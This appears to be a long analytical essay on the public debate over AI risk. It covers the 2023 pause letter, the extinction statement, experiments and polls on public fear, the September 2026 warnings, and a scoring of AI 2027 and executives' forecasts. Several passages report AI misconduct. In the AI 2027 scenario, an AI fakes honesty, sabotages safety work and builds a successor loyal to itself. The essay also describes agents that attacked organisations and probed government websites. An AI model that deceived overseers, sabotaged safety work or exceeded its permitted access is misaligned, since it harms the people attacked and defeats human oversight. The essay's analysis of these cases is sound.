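| Outcome | Propaganda, lost jobs and perhaps loss of control, or a "flourishing future" | Human extinction | Better medicine, science and wages, unless China wins | Exploited workers, stolen data and concentrated power |
| Cause | Laboratories racing to build systems nobody understands | Not given | Intelligence that people own and control | Companies pursuing profit |
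| Remedy | A pause, then audited safety rules | Make the risk a global priority | Build fast, and use AI for defence | Rules on transparency and accountability |
| Who should act | Laboratories, or governments if they won't | Not given | Companies, with governments as partners | Regulators, with a say for the people most affected |
| Dates or tests | Six months for the pause, none for the dangers | None | No dates, but a few checkable claims | The harms are current, so people can look for them now |

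The worst fears in the pause letter appeared as questions, such as whether people should "automate away all the jobs", so no outcome could prove the signatories wrong. Even the demand for a six-month pause was vague. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell's objection that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. A limit on the computation used in training would have been easier to check.

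The extinction statement was deliberately short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the organisers explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, their announcement on the forum LessWrong, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme. Like the open letter of 2015, the statement was vague enough for people with very different views to sign. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, included new biological weapons in his own list of causes, which he gave in an email to journalists.

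Andreessen considered the fear of extinction unscientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" That is a fair criticism of the statement, but some of his own claims are no easier to test. He wrote that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", and a defender of that view could call any period of unemployment temporary.

He also expected competition to make good AI cheap enough for nearly everyone. That has held up well so far, since anyone with an internet connection can use a capable chatbot for free. He said he knew of no proposed harmful use of AI that wasn't already illegal. That was wrong even in 2023, because the United States had no federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes of adults until May 2025.

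Despite their different tones, Andreessen and Gebru's group both think that extinction warnings wrongly treat software as if it had a mind of its own, when people build and control it. But dismissing the risk of extinction doesn't settle how strictly to regulate AI. Andreessen concludes that companies should build as fast as they can, while Gebru and her co-authors want regulators to hold those companies responsible for what their systems produce.

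### Speakers who used both frames

Several of the best-known speakers have both promised enormous benefits and warned of disaster. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Musk has spoken of both the "destruction" of civilisation and an "age of abundance". In 2015 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, joked that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023 and the next year published an optimistic essay about curing diseases. The pause letter ends with the hope of a long "AI summer" in which everyone enjoys the benefits of existing systems.

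These speakers aren't contradicting themselves, and neither are the surveyed researchers who expect AI to go well but still fear disaster. But a company can talk about AI's benefits to attract investors and about its dangers to appear responsible, so critics have reason to ask which of the two affects what the company does.

### Do the warnings advertise the product?

Gebru and her co-authors described the pause letter as "fearmongering and AI hype". Customers and investors who hear that a company's product might end civilisation may conclude that it must be extraordinarily powerful. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, finds it paradoxical that some of the people pursuing the technology most aggressively signed the extinction statement.

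In Andreessen's version of the charge, sincere people are campaigning for AI rules that will protect large companies from competitors. He compares this to Prohibition in the United States, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers profited from. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, notes that Andreessen himself invests in AI start-ups. He therefore has as much to gain from light regulation as the companies he accuses might gain from strict rules.

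Some of the evidence counts against the idea that the warnings were only marketing:

- Many signatories were academics with no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.
- Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.
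- He wrote privately to Musk that May that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public years later through a lawsuit.
- Meta's leaders, who also had AI to sell, didn't sign the extinction statement.
- OpenAI made departing employees promise not to criticise it or risk losing their shares, until journalists exposed the practice in 2024. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that these agreements restricted discussion of all harms. A company that saw extinction warnings as good publicity would have had little reason to silence the former employees most likely to give them.

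Other evidence supports the critics. In May 2023 Altman asked American senators for an agency that would license the most powerful models. A month later *Time* magazine revealed that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 for lighter rules on general-purpose systems such as GPT-3. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous.

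Musk's conduct looks worse, because he registered a new AI company, xAI, the same month he signed the pause letter. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post from the time, argues that a pause would have halted OpenAI's progress while other signatories' companies caught up. Musk's foundation was also the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

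Most plausibly, Altman and Musk sincerely feared AI, wanted to be the ones who built it, and objected to rules that would slow them down. Altman expressed both that fear and that ambition in a private email in 2015. Their motives don't settle whether the danger is real, since a person can profit from an accurate warning.

The claim that extinction talk increased investment is also weak. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear.

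### Hoes and Gilardi test the distraction argument

The most common objection to the 2023 warnings was that they drew limited attention away from present risks. A *Nature* editorial that June urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee later took a similar position. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises the committee's view that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though the committee didn't rule out a catastrophe.

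The philosopher Huw Price, who signed the pause letter, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that critics of extinction talk neglect ordinary principles of risk management, which hold that even a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention. That is a good reason to study the risk of extinction, but it doesn't show that newspapers and governments can pay attention to both kinds of risk without neglecting one.

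In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks draws people's attention away from its immediate harms. The three online experiments, run in 2024, included 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some from Britain. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

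The table shows how people who read about existential risk differed from the control group. A negative figure for immediate harms would support the distraction argument.

| What participants rated | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
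| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons. The −0.42, the only result that suggests distraction, narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment, so it may have been chance. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

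This is good evidence of how individuals answer questions right after reading a few headlines, but it can't show what happens after years of coverage or how a research funder divides its budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open the effects on funding and regulators' attention.

Officials could evidently work on present harms while extinction was in the news. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud and workers' rights as well as the most dangerous models, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 also deals with both kinds of risk. Officials might have done more about present harms without the talk of extinction, but there is no way to test that.

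### What news coverage emphasised

Hope and fear about AI were both increasing in the press well before ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of thirty years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*. They found growing concern about losing control of AI and growing hope about uses such as healthcare.

News coverage of AI became more cautious after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to sort sentences by the kind of situation they describe, such as someone giving a warning. Sentences about danger made up a larger share of coverage than before, and warnings grew especially fast. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without explaining which risks they meant.

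That vagueness makes it hard to tell whether extinction crowded out other subjects. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) cites a finding that 47% of articles centred on AI explicitly discussed risks, but such a count can include anything from data leaks to human extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found national differences in how often journalists covered every category of risk except privacy and security. Studies of whether a newspaper's politics affect its framing of AI have produced mixed results, according to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025).

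### A Harvard audience and a campaigners' test

Headlines changed opinions only slightly in the Zurich experiments, but an evening event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 had a larger effect on some people. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

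Of about 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the middle answer moved up by one. Most (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one.

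Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. The organisers asked the second time at the end of the same event, when some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The result shows that a sympathetic audience can raise its estimates further in an hour, but not that the general public would, or that the change lasted.

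In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which might move them to act. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives.

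Trippenbach and colleagues, campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously, recommend talking about everyday harms to build support for regulation that would also reduce that risk. This nearly reverses the distraction argument, since people worried about extinction would hope to benefit from public attention to present harms.

### What the public fears, and how much

The best long-running American measure is a Pew Research Center question that asks whether people feel more excited or more concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Almost the entire rise happened between December 2022 and August 2023, the months after ChatGPT's release, when the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post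 that collects recent polls, gives 52% for mid-2026 and describes concern as "rising steadily", but the share has changed little since 2023. The share who were more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2023, and was still 10% in 2025.

AI experts are much more hopeful than the American public. In 2024 Pew put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American experts, whom it found through AI conferences.

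| Opinion | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |

Experts know more about the technology, but many also earn their living from it, so their optimism isn't necessarily the more accurate view.

Polls about extinction give high figures that depend heavily on the question. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction statement, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did the following year. People can agree with it without expecting extinction, since even a small risk could deserve priority. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults directly, in a poll for Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely.

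According to SmarterArticles, a POLITICO poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026 found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI someday destroying humanity, but only 37% chose "significant" or "almost certain". The blog concludes that belief in this danger rose after that month's warnings. That doesn't follow, because the two polls it compares asked different questions, and a "moderate risk" can be much less than "likely".

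These fears rarely become a political priority. When the AI Digest survey asked an open question about the country's biggest problem, hardly any Americans named technology. SmarterArticles points to AI's absence from the sixteen worries in a Gallup survey of March 2026, but this is weaker evidence because people could hardly choose a subject that Gallup hadn't listed. In February 2026 about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, in what the campaign group PauseAI, which helped to organise the march, called the largest protest yet about AI safety.

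### The warnings of September 2026

The argument returned to the front pages after AI agents attacked real organisations during tests in the summer of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Klainerman reports that his thread on X received more than 170 million views within days. Also on 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

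Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, supported Coxon the next day. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

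Hubinger's estimate is far more precise than the 2023 statement, because it specifies an event, a probability and a deadline. But it is still almost impossible to test by 2030, since a 10% risk over ten years, if constant from year to year, would reach only about 4% by the end of 2030. Coxon gave shorter timelines in a BBC interview: two years in the worst case, and six months to a year in one scenario involving swarms of agents. He described these as possibilities, so a 2027 without a catastrophe wouldn't prove him wrong either.

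The advertising charge fits Coxon badly, because he had given up his job and, NDTV reported, left before his shares in Anthropic vested. It fits his former employer slightly better, because when a company's own staff call its technology potentially lethal, the company also appears to be near the front of the AI race. In the POLITICO poll, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who issue such warnings believe them.

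Sceptics repeated both of the older objections. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the *Guardian* that Terminator scenarios were a distraction from real problems. Klainerman disputes the mechanism, arguing that today's systems get better at objectives people give them and that nobody has shown one that keeps improving itself without human direction. He compares this with biologists' long and unsuccessful effort to build a living cell from simple chemicals. They have made many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. This is a reasonable doubt about an intelligence explosion, but it is less reassuring about accidents, since the agents that broke into other organisations' systems that summer did so without first improving themselves.

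On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he argued for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also endorsed the essay. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and set penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons.

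Like Andreessen at the end of his essay, President Trump framed the real danger as losing to China. Asked on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, he said he wasn't, and that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win at AI. He later called the fears a hoax. At the end of the month, CBS News reported that he had promised the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

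### What became of the pause

No leading laboratory publicly agreed to the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, but the company was following its own schedule. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. No government imposed the moratorium that the signatories had wanted if the companies refused.

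Governments did act on some of their other requests. Within a year, Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models. Biden's executive order also required companies to report very large training runs, much as the signatories had proposed, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

OpenAI stopped some training in 2026, first for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites. Both times, a single company was responding to its own failures, whereas signatories of the 2023 pause letter had asked for a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors". Three and a half years after the letter, 48% of respondents in the POLITICO poll thought AI was already good enough and wanted development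 paused, while 31% wanted it to continue.

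## Scenarios and company predictions for the late 2020s

Four widely read texts from 2024 and 2025 describe the next few years as a chain of events, each causing the next. In "Situational Awareness" (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected automated AI research to produce superintelligence by about 2030. "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, describes the benefits of very capable AI. *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario that in one version ends with human extinction. "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would take decades to change society.

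| Text | Chain of events | Dated claims | Step that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | More computing power and better algorithms produce automated AI researchers, who build superintelligence, and governments step in | AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Larger language models become independent researchers |
| Amodei | Millions of copies of a very capable model speed up science, above all biology | "Powerful AI" perhaps as early as 2026, then 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | More intelligence removes the main delays in research |
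| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Automated coding speeds up AI research until AI surpasses people at everything | Superhuman coding in March 2027 and superintelligence that December | AI learns to choose good experiments as well as to code them |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People and institutions adapt slowly, so AI's effects spread slowly | Change over decades | Organisations don't hand over control before AI is reliable |

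A scenario with many steps is less likely to come true than any one of its steps. If each of five steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 33% chance (0.8^5). Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts this in a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026). He says vague claims are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

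### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

Aschenbrenner estimated that the computation used to train the best models and the efficiency of algorithms were each roughly tripling every year. Together, these amounted to a gain of about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold between 2023 and 2027. He compared the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027. He also expected developers to turn chatbots into agents that could work alone for weeks.

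He therefore called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Companies could then run enormous numbers of automated researchers and perhaps make a decade of progress in a year. The argument is weakest where it infers ability from computation, because nobody can work out from a trend in computation how much of it a model would need to do a good researcher's job.

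*Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum from around mid-2026, marks the 2027 claim and the government project as open. It judges AI revenue to be well behind Aschenbrenner's forecast. He had extrapolated, "very naively" in his own words, to one big technology company earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. No company did, but by mid-August press reports put OpenAI above $40 billion and Anthropic above $65 billion, so their combined revenue passed his figure only slightly late.

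### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the first part of his definition, a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". Under his definition, the model can also work alone on tasks that take people days or weeks, and run as millions of copies, each faster than a person. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

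Amodei's essay is mostly about what would happen next. He predicted that AI could help biologists prevent or cure most diseases within a decade, and he hoped for very fast economic growth in poor countries. He also listed limits that intelligence can't remove, such as the time cells take to grow and the rules that protect patients. But he argued that clinical trials are slow mainly because many drugs barely work, and that regulators cleared the effective COVID-19 vaccines within months.

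Nobody can score this prediction until powerful AI exists. If that happens in 2027, the century of progress in biology he predicted would be due between 2032 and 2037.

### How automated coding could speed up AI research

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and measures the effect of AI on research with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

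| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Write code under careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Outperform the best human coders, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with some human guidance | 10 |
| September 2027 | Outperform the best human researchers | 50 |

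In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder in March 2027, each working 30 times as fast. Its research is only four times as fast, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes eight weeks of coding and four weeks of running experiments and deciding what to try next. If coding took no time, the project would still take four weeks, so research would be three times as fast.

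To raise the multiplier further, the AI has to get better at the work that fills the other four weeks. OpenBrain uses its new coders to build training exercises that teach "research taste", the ability to pick experiments worth running. If that skill turned out to be very hard to teach, the multiplier might stay near 4 for years. The multiplier excludes growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress and continues at its normal speed, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

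AI 2027 treated 2027 as the most likely year for superhuman coding, but most of its authors had later medians, including Lifland, whose median was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. AI 2027 also estimated that the later stages could go up to five times faster or slower than it described.

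### The two endings

In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-4, has goals that nobody intended by September 2027. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the company could check its honesty only on questions with clear answers, so the model learned to look honest. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, somebody leaks their memo, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using it.

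In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue because a Chinese rival is two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. Most senior officials come to trust the successor as an adviser. In 2030, the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts down Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and becomes very rich, but a small group of people controls the superintelligence.

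Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because they found it more plausible. Much of that ending depends on their guess that by April 2027 leading models would stop reasoning in written English and instead use long strings of numbers that people can't read. They acknowledge that if models keep writing out their thoughts fairly honestly, people would detect bad goals much more easily and the story would be "more optimistic".

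Even the faster of these scenarios doesn't include mass unemployment at first. In October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year.

### Why slow diffusion might limit benefit and danger

Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the invention of AI methods could be fast, but that product development and adoption would usually be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

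On this view, the benefits arrive slowly because a hospital, for example, has to test a tool, retrain its staff and reorganise their work. Serious dangers should also arrive slowly, because a hospital wouldn't let a program run everything if it was too unreliable to order medicines. People would therefore notice failures while the stakes were still low. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended making societies better at withstanding accidents and attacks, rather than restricting who can develop AI.

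The argument applies better to hospitals than to AI companies. In *AI 2027*, the danger can begin with little AI adoption in the rest of the economy, because one company uses AI to do its own research. That company has enthusiastic staff, faces little regulation and sees results quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that more research would bring proportionally faster progress, noting that AI researchers were already publishing far more papers and tended to work on the same popular ideas. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether AI research has its own bottlenecks than about hospitals.

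### A pace of 65%

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's first year in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measure they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. In its simplest form, the calculation is

pace = time the scenario allowed / time it took

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 was published in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at about 33% of the scenario's pace (2 / 6).

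| Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Across all categories, they put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's final year begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, which moves it to December 2027 and superintelligence to the middle of 2029. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added that the true pace was "more like 75%", which would bring superintelligence forward to about the end of 2028.

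The result depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the plain average was 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead, because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of how capable AI would be. Their choice lowered the result, which makes their grade easier to trust.

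The curve originally published for time horizons was drawn incorrectly. Actual progress was 66% of the pace shown by that curve, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model.

The lowest score was for how much AI helps researchers, and it is the hardest to interpret. According to AI Futures Project, a METR experiment conducted after publication found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The project's team concluded that AI had been less useful in early 2025 than it had thought, and its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. Lifland said on the blog Second Thoughts, where an outside grader had questioned the results, that a score of 17% came mostly from this correction rather than from slow improvement.

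*Checking in on AI-2027*, another outside review from the autumn of 2025, was more favorable, putting reality "roughly one month behind the scenario". A one-month delay after five or six months means progress at about 80% of the predicted pace, so this verdict is closer to the forecasters' own than it sounds. The reviewer also warned that these were the easiest predictions to check.

Some of these predictions were also easy to make. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that their description of how companies train chatbots was already accurate in April 2025. Their prediction that AI products would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 was less successful. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo count this only as a possible exception, because users had encouraged some of it.

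AI 2027 predicted that the leading AI company would have annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026. Reports put both OpenAI and Anthropic above the revenue figure by the end of September. The predicted valuation looks too high, since Bloomberg reported that month that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The scenario also had China's government begin nationalising AI research in mid-2026, but there is no public sign of that.

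### Where the "normal technology" view did better and worse

Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions have held up best on adoption. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compares the Census Bureau's estimate that 18% of firms use AI with a late-2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Many employees evidently use it before their employers have changed anything. Unemployment and productivity have also changed little, as most economists would expect if AI spreads slowly.

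But adoption is accelerating. On the Census Bureau's older question, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Spending has also grown much faster than a comparison with electricity would suggest. Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic rose more than fourfold in the first nine months of 2026. Much of this comes from programming, where users can test the result immediately and discard it if it fails.

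Narayanan and Kapoor did worse on persuasion. They predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donor may be happy to give, so this isn't quite the task in the prediction, but it is much closer to that task than Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have expected AI to get.

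The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in the summer of 2026 are evidence for both sides. Hugging Face hadn't adopted the agents that harmed it, so its own caution couldn't protect it. But the damage was limited, people discovered it within days or months, and OpenAI stopped some of its training, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expected societies to learn from failures.

*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a bolder reply to the scenario by a different sceptic, predicts that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary happens" and AI is "still not meaningfully self-improving". The first prediction already looks doubtful, though that depends on what counts as "particularly scary".

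### What executives promised, word for word

The exact words matter here, as they did with PwC's "up to" 14%.

| Claim | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024: AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Mostly missed. Software companies changed, but most firms reported no effect |
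| Altman, January 2025: AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write "essentially all" code in 12 months | March 2026 | Missed |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "we expect" powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
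| Altman, June 2025: systems that find "novel insights" will likely arrive in 2026 | End of 2026 | Came true in mathematics |
| Altman, October 2025: an automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Altman, October 2025: a "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open |

*2025 in AI predictions*, a graded collection of old forecasts, rates Musk's claim "mostly false" because AI was already better than people at some things and much worse at others. In January 2026, Musk moved the date to the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest.

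Amodei's claim about code did not hold even at his own company. In October 2025 he said that it had come true at Anthropic and at some of its customers. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote "over 80%" of the company's merged code that May. That figure is self-reported, and few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic. He was still much closer than his critics may have expected, since Anthropic puts the share before February 2025 in the low single digits.

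His forecast for powerful AI is harder to judge because he wrote in his essay only that it "could" come as early as 2026, which can hardly turn out false. Anthropic used the stronger word "expect" in a later version it sent to the White House. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date but wanted a more precise claim with milestones, and thought the forecast was unlikely to come true.

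By Amodei's definition, powerful AI can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. In *AI #196*, from late November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the proof holds, AI has met the theorem-proving part of the definition. In the same issue, Mowshowitz called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing.

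OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met its goal of building a research intern, which it defined as a system that works under human direction and completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The result comes from OpenAI's own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The claim is reasonable, since human interns need help too, but Altman hadn't published a test for the goal when he set it.

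Outside researchers have found similarly mixed results. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

The best evidence that AI has a large effect on AI progress came in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That implies AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8), which the update calculates is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

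METR's estimate deserves more weight than a company's claims about itself, but it is very uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. If the figure were 1.3 and the same share were due to AI, the speed-up would be only about 1.2, and the lead over the scenario would probably disappear.

Several other findings don't show a lasting doubling. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. It had been rising by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. The index covers released models, so it might not yet reflect a very recent acceleration inside one company.

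Estimates of time saved on coding also tend to exaggerate the effect on research. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. AI Futures Project thought this sped up research by much less, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. Epoch AI studied engineers who work on OpenAI's coding tool and had language models estimate how long their output would have taken without AI. It treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because an engineer who builds ten small tools with AI might have built only two without it, so she hasn't saved the time the other eight would have taken.

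Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and the figure doesn't measure how fast the work is going. Other companies are making similar claims, also without giving a speed. *2027*, a personal newsletter by the Random Archivist, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (recursive self-improvement). It also reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to improve AI.

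### The authors' changing dates

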